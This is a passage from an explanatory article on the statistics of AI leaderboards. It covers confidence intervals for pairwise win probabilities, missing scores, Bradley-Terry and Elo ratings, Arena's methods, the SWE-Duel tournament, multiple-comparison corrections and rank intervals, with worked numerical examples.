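These experiments measure stability rather than accuracy, because they compare each method's ranking with its own ranking on the full data. A method that always listed systems alphabetically would have a perfect tau of 1. A method that moves systems towards the middle can be stable partly because it responds less to the scores that remain. The results also depend on the gaps being random. Himmi and colleagues list the dependence on the assumed noise model as a limitation.

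### What happens to the confidence interval

Another limitation they mention is that a system's missing score may be for the one task it does poorly, which would make the ranking misleading. They propose their confidence interval to recognize such cases. It is the Hoeffding interval around the average of M(i,j), with n equal to the number of times the two systems were compared.

Suppose X and Y enter another benchmark, this time with 100 tasks. Both have scores on 60 of them, and X wins all 60. Neither has a score on the other 40, so the method fills each of those with 0.5. The estimated win probability is

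(60 × 1 + 40 × 0.5)/100 = 0.80.

With 60 comparisons, the two-sided 95% half-width is 0.175, so the interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.98. It excludes 1, even though X won every comparison that took place.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average is likely to fall from its expected value. If p is the true win probability, the expected value of this average is 0.6p + 0.2, not p. The inequality therefore bounds the sampling error but not the imputation error, which is 0.4 × (p − 0.5) in this example. With 40% of the tasks missing, the estimate cannot exceed 0.80, and the upper end of the interval cannot exceed 0.975. If p is 0.99, the nominal 95% interval has zero coverage. More data makes the problem worse, because with 600 wins and 400 gaps the estimate is still 0.80 but the interval shrinks to between 0.74 and 0.86.

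When both systems lack scores on the same tasks, imputation pulls the estimate towards 0.5 but not past it, so it can hide a real lead but not reverse it. When only one system lacks scores, imputation can reverse the lead. Suppose X and Y both have scores on 100 tasks and X wins them all. On another 300 tasks, X has no score and Y is the best of nine tested systems. The formula gives X a probability of only 1/10 of being ahead of Y on each of those, so the estimate is (100 + 30)/400 = 0.325. With 100 comparisons, the interval runs from 0.19 to 0.46. This is entirely below 0.5, so Y counts as the better system under the rule of Himmi and colleagues.

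The error comes from assuming that X is equally likely to rank anywhere among the nine tested systems. X's 100 wins over Y are strong evidence against that assumption, but the method cannot use them because it treats each task separately.

Without any assumption about the missing scores, the first example shows only that X's share of the full 100 tasks is between 0.60 and 1.00, since X might have lost all 40 missing tasks or won them all. This range doesn't account for sampling error, which would widen it for a claim about new tasks.

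### Scores missing for a reason

Missing scores do the least harm when the gaps are unrelated to how well the systems would have performed. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) tests ranking methods under three standard patterns of missing data. Scores are *missing completely at random* if the gaps are unrelated to any scores, *missing at random* if the gaps depend only on information the evaluator has, and *missing not at random* if the gaps depend on the missing scores themselves.

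The paper lists slow connections, exceeded rate limits and safety refusals as causes of empty responses, and discusses them all under the first pattern. This is reasonable for a rate limit that can interrupt any question, but doubtful for refusals, because a system refuses some kinds of question more than others. If one system refuses medical questions and the other answers them, deleting those questions removes a real difference.

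Scores are even less likely to be missing at random in developers' own reports, since a developer can leave out a poor result. Giving missing scores the middle rank rewards this, because omitting any score that puts a system in the lower half of the tested systems improves its average expected rank. In the XTREME example, M6 came last of seven in classification. Without that score, it would rise from ninth place to seventh overall.

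Ranking a system last wherever its score is missing would remove the incentive but create a different bias. Some elections treat candidates whom a voter has not ranked as tied for last place, and Zhang objects that this treats a lack of knowledge as disapproval. How to score a gap should depend on why it exists. A system that crashed or ran out of time under the rules of the test should get a loss, but no result should be recorded for a system that nobody ran.

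### Using only the shared tasks

The simplest alternative is to estimate each win probability from the comparisons that took place. Zhang does this for ranked lists, using only the lists that include both items and keeping a separate count for each pair. For X and Y on the benchmark of 100 tasks, the estimate is 60/60 = 1. The Hoeffding interval runs from 0.82 to 1 and the Wilson interval from 0.94 to 1. Both intervals apply to tasks like the 60 on which both systems have scores. They apply to the other 40 only if the reason scores are missing is unrelated to which system would have won.

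Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, makes this condition a rule. Before comparing systems, the evaluator checks that each has results in every task category the claim covers. If not, the evaluator must either report that the data do not support the comparison or limit the claim to the shared categories. Any other choice requires a model of the unobserved results.

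Huang applies the rule to AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 runs by four web agents. The Llama 3.3 agent has no runs on VisualWebArena, one of the four task groups, so a comparison of all four agents has to leave that group out. The order of the agents stayed the same when the other three groups received equal weight. But VisualWebArena was one of two groups on which GPT-4o had the highest success rate, so leaving it out removed some of the evidence in GPT-4o's favour.

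Some pairs of systems may also have no task in common. In the XTREME example, this is true of 15 of the 45 pairs. M7 was evaluated only on retrieval and M8 only on structured prediction, so there is no direct evidence about which is better. Because different pairs share different tasks, the win probabilities may not fit any consistent ranking. Using only the tasks that all systems were evaluated on would give every pair the same basis for comparison, but in this example no such task exists.

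Statistical models can use the incomplete results that these restrictions discard. Lin and Lin fit one ability to each model and a separate curve to each benchmark, relating ability to expected score. For the same models, they compared abilities fitted to a suite of ten benchmarks with abilities fitted to their full collection. The average rank correlation between fitted abilities and results on held-out benchmarks was 0.804 with the suite and 0.839 with the full collection. The sparse results therefore added useful information about general ability, although the gain was modest.

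Zeng and Papailiopoulos instead predict each missing score from the model's other scores and from patterns across the whole table. Unlike the middle rank, this prediction can account for a system's strong results elsewhere. When they hid known scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points. That is accurate enough to separate a strong model from a weak one, but similar models often differ by less. They tested the method only on published scores, and the scores that developers withhold may be harder to predict. A predicted win should not increase n in the formula for the interval, because it is not an additional comparison.

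## Intervals from the Bradley-Terry model

An evaluator can estimate a win probability even for two systems that have never met, as long as other systems link them. If X usually beats Z and Z usually beats Y, then X probably beats Y. The Bradley-Terry model puts numbers on this reasoning. It gives each system i one strength, β_i, and derives every win probability from a difference in strength:

p(i,j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(β_i − β_j))).

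Zermelo introduced the Bradley-Terry model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026). Two systems of equal strength each have a win probability of 0.5, and a strength difference of 1 gives the stronger system a win probability of 0.73. Adding the same number to every strength does not change any win probability, so software fixes one system's strength at zero or makes all the strengths sum to zero.

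Some tools report s_i = exp(β_i) instead. The formula is then p(i,j) = s_i/(s_i + s_j). *Reliable, Reproducible, and Really Fast Leaderboards with Evalica* (Ustalov, 2024) uses it to turn scores into a table of win rates.

### The Elo scale

Leaderboards often publish strengths on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so for a gap of g points

p = 1/(1 + 10^(−g/400)).

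| Gap in points | Win probability |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.529 |
| 50 | 0.571 |
| 100 | 0.640 |
| 200 | 0.760 |
| 400 | 0.909 |

One unit of β equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. X's share of 0.56 against Y corresponds to a difference in β of ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.241, or 42 points. A 20-point lead means that the leading system wins about 53 comparisons in 100.

### How a third system adds information

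Maximum likelihood chooses the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Changing X's strength changes the predicted results against all of X's opponents, so X's results against Z also limit how strong X can be relative to Y.

Suppose X and Y had met only 25 times, with 14 wins for X, which is again a share of 0.56. Against a third system, Z, X won 420 to 270 and Y won 330 to 270. The odds are 14 to 9 for X against Z and 11 to 9 for Y against Z, which imply odds of 14 to 11 for X against Y. These invented counts agree exactly with the direct result, so the fitted win probability is 0.56.

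For a single pair, the variance of the estimated strength difference is 1/wins + 1/losses. The direct results give 1/14 + 1/11 = 0.162. The route through Z has two links, whose variances add up: 0.0061 + 0.0067 = 0.0128. To combine the two sources, add their reciprocals:

1/0.162 + 1/0.0128 = 6.2 + 78.0 = 84.2.

The combined variance is 1/84.2 = 0.0119. About 93% of the information about X and Y comes from their results against Z. Together, the two sources are as informative as about 342 direct comparisons.

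Fang and colleagues note that a global ranking requires every system to be linked to every other through some chain of comparisons. Maximum likelihood also gives no finite estimate for a system that has won all its comparisons, because a higher strength always fits the data better. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to a software package, includes an analysis of lizard fights in which one lizard has an estimated strength of 37 and a standard error of about 39 million, the usual sign of this problem. A bias-reduced version of maximum likelihood keeps all the estimates finite.

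### An interval for one pair

Software for the Bradley-Terry model reports each strength relative to a reference system, together with a covariance matrix for the estimates. As with paired scores, the variance of a difference includes the covariance:

Var(β_X − β_Y) = Var(β_X) + Var(β_Y) − 2 Cov(β_X, β_Y).

With Z as the reference, the interval for X against Y takes five steps:

1. The strengths are 0.442 for X and 0.201 for Y, a difference of 0.241.
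2. The variance of the difference is 0.00587 + 0.00648 − 0.00047 = 0.01188.
3. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.109.
4. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.241 ± 1.96 × 0.109, or 0.028 to 0.455. On the Elo scale it runs from 5 to 79 points.
5. The formula for p converts the two ends to 0.507 and 0.612.

X and Y are therefore a decided pair. The 25 direct comparisons alone would have given an interval of 0.37 to 0.74. The same steps give an interval of 0.516 to 0.603 for the original result of 280 wins in 500, with no third system, and this matches the Wilson interval.

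The covariance is small here because Z has played both systems hundreds of times. Now suppose that the reference is a fourth system, W, which has played only Z and split 40 comparisons evenly:

| | Z as reference | W as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of X's strength | 0.00587 | 0.10587 |
| Variance of Y's strength | 0.00648 | 0.10648 |
| Twice the covariance | 0.00047 | 0.20047 |
| Variance of the difference | 0.01188 | 0.01188 |

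The strengths of X and Y are both estimated relative to W, so they share the uncertainty in W's strength. That uncertainty cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Ignoring their covariance would give an interval of 0.34 to 0.76 for the same data.

### The bootstrap and the sandwich

These variances are valid only if the model is correct and each comparison has a winner, but the bootstrap requires neither condition. The evaluator resamples the comparisons, fits the model to each new set, and takes the middle 95% of the differences between X's and Y's strengths as the interval. Both strengths in each difference come from the same fit, so the spread of the differences already reflects the covariance between the two estimates.

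The drawback is computing time. In Ustalov's tests on 1.7 million votes for 129 models, one fit took 52 seconds with Chatbot Arena's code and 1.2 seconds with his own. A thousand repetitions would take more than 14 hours with the slower code and about 20 minutes with the faster.

The "sandwich" covariance, A⁻¹BA⁻¹, needs only one fit. A measures how sharply the likelihood peaks at the fitted strengths, and B measures how far the results scatter around the predictions. If the model is correct, A and B are about equal and the formula reduces to A⁻¹, the ordinary covariance.

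With only two systems, A is the sum of p̂(1 − p̂) over all comparisons, and B is the sum of the squared gaps between each result and p̂. In the earlier example of 25 wins, 15 losses and 60 ties, p̂ is 0.55 and A is 24.75, but the ties reduce B to 9.75. The ordinary variance, 1/A, gives an interval of 0.452 to 0.644. The sandwich variance, B/A², gives 0.488 to 0.610, almost the same as the Wald interval corrected for ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) instead adds a separate term for ties, which significantly improved the model's fit to human votes.

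Neither method corrects for choosing the wrong unit of comparison. When votes or instances come in groups, the evaluator has to either resample whole groups or add up the deviations within each group before calculating B.

### Arena's method in 2024 and now

The 2024 paper *Chatbot Arena* estimated the win matrix without the Bradley-Terry model. For each pair, it divided each vote on that pair by the probability of showing the pair, counted votes on other pairs as zero, and averaged over all votes. The estimate is unbiased even when some pairs appear more often than others, but it is noisy because it depends on how many times the pair happens to appear. For an even match with about 200 votes, the 95% half-width is about 0.10, compared with 0.07 for a plain share of wins.

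The paper based its ranking on Bradley-Terry strengths, which had replaced the website's earlier Elo scores. It weighted each vote by the inverse of the probability that its pair was sampled, so that every pair counted equally. It used sandwich intervals because, in a simulation, they were smaller in large samples than intervals from a version of the bootstrap.

The website, now called Arena, nevertheless used the bootstrap for its published intervals until July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. It then switched to a formula based on the central limit theorem, which gave nearly identical intervals in far less time. The same update introduced an improved weighting scheme that gives less weight to pairs that appear often, which widened the intervals. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboards, includes both changes.

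The fit still includes battles against models that no longer appear on the leaderboard. Arena explains that these battles reduce the variance of the listed models' scores, just as Z's results did for X and Y.

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary chats. These votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat. Arena added a term to its Bradley-Terry model for each bias. Sports statisticians handle home advantage the same way. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* estimates from baseball data that playing at home multiplies a team's odds of winning by 1.35.

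The leaderboard shows each model's score with a half-width, its number of votes, its rank and a "rank spread". Arena defines the best rank in the spread as one more than the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst rank is one more than the number of models whose upper ends lie above its lower end. On 18 November 2026, the top three rows of Arena's text leaderboard were:

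| Rank | Developer | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |

The leader had about a fifth as many votes as the model in second place. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a study in which Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. Uneven comparison counts could make a newer model look stronger than it was. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* states that its weighting keeps scores unbiased regardless of how often each model appears. But weighting does not add votes, and the leader's wide interval is the better guide to how much its score could still change.

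### One error bar per system

Arena's rank spread uses one interval per model. Wang argues that one error bar per model cannot, in general, be right for every pair, because the difference between two similar models has a smaller variance than the difference between two dissimilar ones.

Wang's example has three models, A, B and B′, where B and B′ are similar. A long error bar for A and short ones for B and B′ could work. But no set of individual error bars works after adding a fourth model, A′, that is similar to A. Suppose that the variance of a difference is 1 within each similar pair and 9 between any other two models. The individual variances of A and A′ must then add up to 1, as must those of B and B′, so all four total 2. But those of A and B must add up to 9, as must those of A′ and B′, so the same four must also total 18.

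This objection applies to what leaderboards display, not to the Bradley-Terry model, because the model's covariance matrix gives a separate variance for every pair. Arena could publish that matrix or the interval for each difference.

Readers who only check whether intervals overlap would miss the difference between the first and third models in November, whose intervals are 1516 to 1536 and 1505 to 1517. If the covariance is zero, the half-width for the difference is √(10² + 6²) = 11.7, so the 15-point gap has an interval of about 3 to 27 points, or 0.505 to 0.538 as a win probability. As a single comparison, the first model is rated significantly higher than the third. The interval would include zero only if the two estimates had a correlation below about −0.74.

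Wang also objects that a strength combines a pair's own results with results against other models. Publishing the covariance would not fix this. In the example above, 93% of the information about X and Y came from comparisons with Z, so the interval depends heavily on the assumption that results against Z predict results between X and Y.

### What one scale cannot represent

A win matrix for N systems contains N(N − 1)/2 separate probabilities, but the Bradley-Terry model has only N − 1 free strength parameters. For 50 systems, it fits 1,225 probabilities with 49 parameters. It does this by assuming that odds multiply. If A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, the odds are 1.5 and 2.33, so the model gives A odds of 3.5 against C, a probability of 0.78.

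Cycles break this rule. In the earlier cycle of A, B and C, every win probability was one-third or two-thirds, but the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three systems the same strength and every pair a win probability of 0.5. After 10,000 comparisons of each pair, the sandwich interval would run from about 0.49 to 0.51, which excludes all the true values. The sandwich is robust only in that its interval is valid for the difference between the best-fitting strengths, and that difference may imply a win probability that doesn't match the pair's true one.

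The usual reply is that evaluators can check how well the Bradley-Terry model fits. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* fits it to citations among four statistics journals, counting each citation as a win for the cited journal. With three free strength parameters, the model matches the results for the six pairs of journals closely enough that, if it were correct, chance alone would produce a larger misfit about 23% of the time. Results for language models are mixed. Whether cycles appeared among Xu and colleagues' 20 models depended on how they averaged the judge's verdicts.

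Such checks work best for pairs with many direct comparisons, where the model is least necessary. The 25 comparisons between X and Y are too few to detect even a large departure from the fitted 0.56. For a pair with hundreds of comparisons, an evaluator can report the direct interval next to the model's and investigate if they disagree.

### Strengths that vary with the prompt

A system's strength may also depend on what users ask. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, replace each fixed strength with a function of the prompt:

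β_i(x) = a_i + b_i · x,

where x describes the prompt, for example by its length or topic. The win probability for a given prompt then depends on β_i(x) − β_j(x).

Their method calculates intervals for these differences, widened to hold for many pairs at once, and uses them to find each model's possible ranks. It leaves the order of two models open when the data cannot separate them. They argue that intervals around individual models' strengths are generally the wrong starting point, because ranks depend only on comparisons between models.

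In one example, drawn from a dataset of about 55,000 human comparisons, the estimated order of five older models changes as prompts get longer. The ranges of possible ranks for GPT-4-1106 and Vicuna-7b are narrow for short prompts and widen for long ones, until the data no longer support an order among several of the models.

Some of that widening comes from the method. When strength is modeled as a linear function of prompt length, a small error in the slope has a larger effect on prompts further from the average length. The wide intervals for long prompts therefore reflect a lack of evidence and don't show that the models perform equally well on them.

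A single strength is still useful to someone whose requests resemble the mix in the data. For other users, Arena publishes separate leaderboards by type of prompt, which are less precise. Its expert category contained 5.5% of all prompts when it opened in November 2025. With that share of the votes, intervals would be about four times as wide as on the full leaderboard.

### SWE-Duel: eleven entrants and fifty matches

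A Bradley-Terry ranking from a small tournament can leave the order of the systems uncertain. In *SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026), two coding agents set each other programming tasks. One adds a feature to a real code repository and hides a bug in it. The other reviews the code without being told there is a bug, and wins the turn if its revision passes every test. The agent with more points after 30 turns wins the match.

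Ten entrants, each a language model with an agent program, all played one another. An eleventh then joined and played five matches, for a total of 50 matches and 1,500 turns. Minn and colleagues fitted strengths to the match results, counting a draw as half a win, and calculated intervals from 1,000 bootstrap samples of the matches. Six of the eleven were:

| Entrant | Won–drawn–lost | Strength from matches | 95% interval | Strength from turns |
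|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex CLI | 8–1–1 | +2.82 | +1.30 to +9.48 | +0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, mini-swe-agent | 8–0–2 | +2.46 | +1.10 to +8.95 | +0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, mini-swe-agent | 5–3–1 | +2.13 | −0.57 to +6.95 | +0.19 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, mini-swe-agent | 3–2–4 | +0.49 | −1.45 to +3.34 | +0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 2–2–6 | −1.41 | −6.91 to +1.33 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, mini-swe-agent | 0–1–4 | −4.55 | −12.57 to −2.45 | −0.57 |

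No two adjacent entrants in the ranking of eleven were distinguishable at the 95% level. The first-placed entrant could rank anywhere from first to fifth. But the first and last entrants were distinguishable, since their intervals are far apart.

The extreme upper limits come from the problem with unbeaten systems. GPT-5.5 with Codex CLI won all but two of its matches. A bootstrap sample of 50 matches leaves out both of those about 13% of the time, which gives the agent a perfect record and no finite strength estimate. An upper limit of +9.48 therefore reflects how the software handles such samples more than the agent's strength.

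Minn and colleagues also fitted the model to the 1,500 single turns. GPT-5.5 with Codex CLI dropped to fourth, and Claude Opus 4.8 with mini-swe-agent took the lead. The 1,500 turns include 281 that an entrant won automatically because its opponent had failed to produce a valid task. Without those 281, GPT-5.5 with mini-swe-agent came first.

The order remained uncertain even with thirty times as many results. Each entrant's opponents all faced the same tasks, so the turns were not independent. When Minn and colleagues resampled whole tasks to allow for this, the new leader could rank anywhere from first to eighth. The shared tasks also mean that an entrant's matches are not independent of one another, which the bootstrap over matches ignores. For example, one agent won ten turns with its hidden bugs, and nine of those wins came from a single task.

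## Reading a grid of intervals

The eleven SWE-Duel entrants form 55 pairs, but a ranked list puts only ten of those pairs next to each other. A grid shows all 55. Its rows and columns list the systems in the same order, from best to worst. The cell in row i and column j shows whether the interval for p(i,j) excludes 0.5, in which direction and by how much.

Take five invented systems, A to E, with 500 comparisons for every pair and no ties. The row system's share of wins against each column system is:

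| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| B | | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| C | | | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| D | | | | 0.59 |

The lower half would only repeat this information. With Hoeffding's half-width of 0.061, the interval for A against D runs from 0.579 to 0.701. Its nearer end is 0.079 above 0.5, and this distance goes into the grid:

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
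| A | undecided | 0.009 | 0.079 | 0.149 |
| B | | undecided | 0.039 | 0.119 |
| C | | | 0.009 | 0.089 |
| D | | | | 0.029 |

The distances are usually largest near the top right corner, where the best systems are compared with the worst, and smallest near the diagonal, where systems are compared with their neighbours in the ranking. A decided cell that breaks this pattern is worth checking. For instance, if D had decidedly beaten A, a single ranking would misdescribe that pair.

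Some grids show P values instead of distances. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) marks each pair of translation systems with one, two or three stars, for P values below 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001. The paper warns against comparing its grids with an official one based on far more judgments. A small lead can get three stars if there are enough judgments, so the stars do not show how large the lead is. The distance from 0.5 also depends on the amount of data, but it is the smallest lead inside the interval.

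### The WMT English-German grid

Himmi and colleagues drew a grid for English-to-German systems from WMT, an annual machine-translation competition, after deleting 20% of the scores. A green cell marks a pair whose interval excludes 0.5 in favour of the higher-ranked system, and a deeper green marks a greater distance from 0.5. The four highest-ranked systems (9, 1, 16 and 15) form a distinct block that outperforms the others with high confidence. The green is weaker near the diagonal because systems with neighbouring ranks perform more similarly.

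The block supports choosing one of the four leaders over the systems below them, but not choosing system 9 over system 1. That choice depends on the two systems' cell, which lies next to the diagonal.

The pale cells are hard to interpret because the paper gives two error levels for the same grid, 0.1 in the text and 0.01 in the caption. The half-width is proportional to √(−ln δ), and ln 0.01 is twice ln 0.1, so the intervals at 0.01 are √2 times as wide. With 500 comparisons, the published formula gives half-widths of 0.048 at the 0.1 level and 0.068 at the 0.01 level. A share of 0.56 would therefore be green at 0.1 but undecided at 0.01. Dark cells would probably be decided at either level. At both levels, the intervals don't account for any bias from filling in the deleted scores.

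### Undecided does not mean equal

Before any correction for the number of pairs, the interval for A against B runs from 0.469 to 0.591. It includes a win probability of 0.5, an even match, but also 0.59, which is as large as D's observed share against E, so the data do not show that A and B are equally good.

Better measurements can separate systems that looked equal. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), human ratings collected by WMT put seven of eight translation systems into one cluster, a group with no significant differences. A more detailed rating protocol split the same eight systems into seven clusters. The paper's own ratings with WMT's type of protocol produced six, so most of the gain seems to have come from how the raters worked rather than from the new protocol. More clusters do not guarantee a more accurate ranking, since different protocols and metrics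 ranked the systems inconsistently in the same paper.

Unlike equality, undecidedness is not transitive, because two gaps that are each too small to detect can add up to a detectable one. In the uncorrected grid, A and B are undecided, and so are B and C, but A decidedly beats C.

This can make it impossible to sort systems into separate clusters. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) follows WMT's practice for nine systems. It runs a bootstrap test on each of the 36 pairs and places two systems in the same cluster if their difference is not significant. Applied literally to A, B and C, that rule puts B in a cluster with A and also with C, but keeps A and C apart. A grid avoids the problem because each pair has its own cell.

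The advantage in a decided cell can also be small. The interval for A against C starts at 0.509, so A might win only 51 comparisons in 100.

### False verdicts among many pairs

Suppose an evaluator compares 20 equally good systems, which form 190 pairs. If each interval has a 5% chance of wrongly excluding 0.5, the grid will contain 9.5 such errors on average, whether or not the pairs are independent.

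Sorting makes these errors look convincing. It moves the systems with the luckiest results to the top of the grid and those with the unluckiest to the bottom, so the errors cluster in the top right corner, where real differences would also appear.

The *family-wise error rate* is the chance of at least one false verdict among all the pairs examined. The Bonferroni correction limits it to alpha by testing each of m pairs at level alpha/m. This works because the chance that at least one of several errors occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances, however the pairs depend on one another. Hoeffding's half-width becomes

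c = √(ln(2m/alpha) / (2n)).

For ten pairs with 500 comparisons each, it rises from 0.061 to 0.077. The corrected grid is:

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | undecided | undecided | 0.063 | 0.133 |
| B | | undecided | 0.023 | 0.103 |
| C | | | undecided | 0.073 |
| D | | | | 0.013 |

A against C and C against D are now undecided too, each with an interval from 0.493 to 0.647, but A against D is still decided in A's favor. For the 190 pairs of 20 systems, the half-width would be 0.095. The half-width grows slowly with m because m enters the formula only through a logarithm.

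Hoeffding's loose bound causes part of this loss. For an evenly matched pair with 500 comparisons, even the uncorrected Hoeffding interval excludes 0.5 only about 0.6% of the time, so ten such pairs would have a family-wise error rate of at most about 6%. Bonferroni-corrected Wald intervals have half-widths of about 0.062 for shares near 0.57. They leave only A against B and B against C undecided, as in the uncorrected Hoeffding grid. An evaluator with plain wins and losses is therefore better off keeping the correction and using a tighter interval.

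Holm's procedure decides at least as many pairs as Bonferroni with the same guarantee:

1. Calculate a P value for each of the K pairs and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with alpha/K, the next with alpha/(K − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first P value above its threshold. That pair and all the remaining ones are undecided.

To see why the guarantee holds, suppose that K₀ of the K pairs are truly equal. Before its first false verdict, the procedure has passed only pairs that truly differ, so it has passed at most K − K₀ pairs. The threshold at that point is therefore at most alpha/K₀. The chance that any of the K₀ equal pairs has a P value that low is at most alpha.

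In the five-system example, six pairs pass Holm's procedure. For the next two, A against C and C against D, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.0149 on each P value. This bound is above the threshold of 0.05/4 = 0.0125, so Holm leaves the same four pairs undecided as Bonferroni.

Chandrahas used Holm's procedure for the 36 pairs among nine models on MMLU. After 33 pairs had passed, the next threshold was 0.05/3, or about 0.017. An ordinary unpaired test gives the last three pairs P values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03, which miss that threshold, though each pair would have counted as decided if it had been the only comparison. Chandrahas highlights only the eight gaps between neighbouring models but corrected for all 36 pairs, because leaving unreported comparisons out of the correction is a common error.

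Checking the same grid repeatedly as results arrive also adds chances for error. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models on 2,000 questions and checked the results 200 times along the way. Holm's correction at the 5% level kept the error rate below 4% for a single planned check. Over all 200 checks, at least one false statement appeared in 30% of runs with one standard paired test and in 51% with another.

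Their alternative uses an imaginary gambler for each ordered pair of models. On every question, the gambler bets part of the current capital that the first model will outscore the second. If the first model is not better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/alpha times its starting value is at most alpha, however often it is checked. With a Bonferroni correction, the capital must reach N(N − 1)/alpha times its starting value, which is 400 times for five systems at alpha = 0.05. The full method of Khosravi and Huo tests whole orderings of the models and produced a false statement in 1.6% of the simulated runs.

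However, the method yields fewer verdicts at an early planned check than ordinary methods do. Among twenty leading models, it had identified half of the true leads halfway through MMLU, but none halfway through ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

### Why overlapping intervals do not settle a pair

The shortcut of checking whether two systems' separate intervals overlap can miss a real difference because it demands too large a gap.

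Suppose two systems have independent scores with the same standard error, s. Their 95% intervals stop overlapping when the gap between the scores exceeds 2 × 1.96s, or 3.92s. But the standard error of the difference is √2 × s, so the difference is significant at the 5% level once the gap exceeds 1.96 × √2 × s, or about 2.77s. When the gap is between 2.77s and 3.92s, the intervals overlap even though the difference is significant.

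If the two systems are equal, their 95% intervals fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time, so the overlap rule is much stricter than a test at the 0.05 level. A simulation in *Contrasting Diversity Values* gave a similar result, with the 95% intervals overlapping in 99.5% of 10,000 repetitions. Intervals at the 84% level came closest to reproducing that test.

The overlap rule is even stricter for paired data. In Miller's mathematics example, the intervals around Galleon's and Dreadnought's scores would separate only if the scores differed by more than about 2.7 points. Galleon leads by 2.5 points, so the intervals overlap, even though the paired interval for the difference excludes zero.

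For this reason, *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which compares systems that work out which meaning a word has in a sentence, uses a paired bootstrap when two systems' scores are close.

If two ordinary 95% intervals do not overlap, the difference between the two systems is significant at the 5% level, at least before any correction for multiple comparisons. This holds because the standard error of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two separate standard errors. The converse does not hold, since two systems can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap.

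### From decided pairs to rank intervals

A *rank interval* summarizes one system's row and column of the grid as the range of ranks it could hold. If every decided pair is correct, each system that is decidedly better than system i ranks above it, and each one that is decidedly worse ranks below it. Therefore

best rank = 1 + number of systems decidedly better,

worst rank = N − number of systems decidedly worse.

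In the corrected grid, A and B are decidedly better than D, and E is decidedly worse. D's best rank is 1 + 2 = 3 and its worst is 5 − 1 = 4. The intervals for all five systems depend on the correction:

| System | No correction | Holm, one system at a time | Bonferroni, all ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| B | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| C | 2–3 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3–4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 |

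With the correction for all ten pairs, there is at least a 95% chance that all five rank intervals contain the true ranks, because a rank interval can be wrong only if the grid contains a false verdict.

The middle column uses the method from *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026). For each system, the method applies Holm's procedure separately to the tests for systems better than it and the tests for systems worse than it, each at level alpha/2. Each interval has at least 95% coverage on its own, but the chance that at least one of the five is wrong can exceed 5%. These intervals are enough for a developer who chose one system before seeing the results, but a buyer who picks the leader from the finished ranking needs the correction for all pairs.

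Correcting one system at a time can give conflicting results for the same pair. Hoeffding's one-sided bound for A and C is 0.0074. C counts as decidedly worse in A's interval, where the threshold has risen to 0.0125 because E and D have already passed. But A does not count as decidedly better in C's interval, where A is tested first and the threshold is 0.00625.

Rank intervals leave out some of the information in the grid. After the Bonferroni correction, either A or D could be third, but they cannot both be third because A decidedly beats D. A pair can therefore be decided even when its rank intervals overlap.

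Arena nevertheless describes two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. In a dataset of Arena votes that Neuhof and Benjamini analysed, o3 has a rank spread of 2 to 7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash has a spread of 4 to 8, so they are tied by this definition. But o3's score interval (1076 to 1089) is entirely above Gemini 2.5 Flash's (1058 to 1070), so o3 is better under the rule Arena uses to calculate the spreads.

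The dataset contains 45 models with more than 2,000 comparisons each. Neuhof and Benjamini calculated Bradley-Terry strengths and their covariances, then applied Holm's procedure to one model at a time. Their rank intervals matched Arena's rank spreads for 23 models, were wider for 21, and were slightly narrower for the last-placed model.

The close agreement is probably a coincidence, produced by two ways Arena departs from an ordinary test. Arena does not correct for the number of models, but it checks whether separate intervals overlap, which is stricter than testing the difference. For two independent estimates with equal standard errors, the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 2.77 standard errors of the difference. When one of 45 models is compared with the others, Holm's first threshold is about 3.25 standard errors of the difference, and later thresholds are lower.

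### Why the bootstrap fails when systems tie

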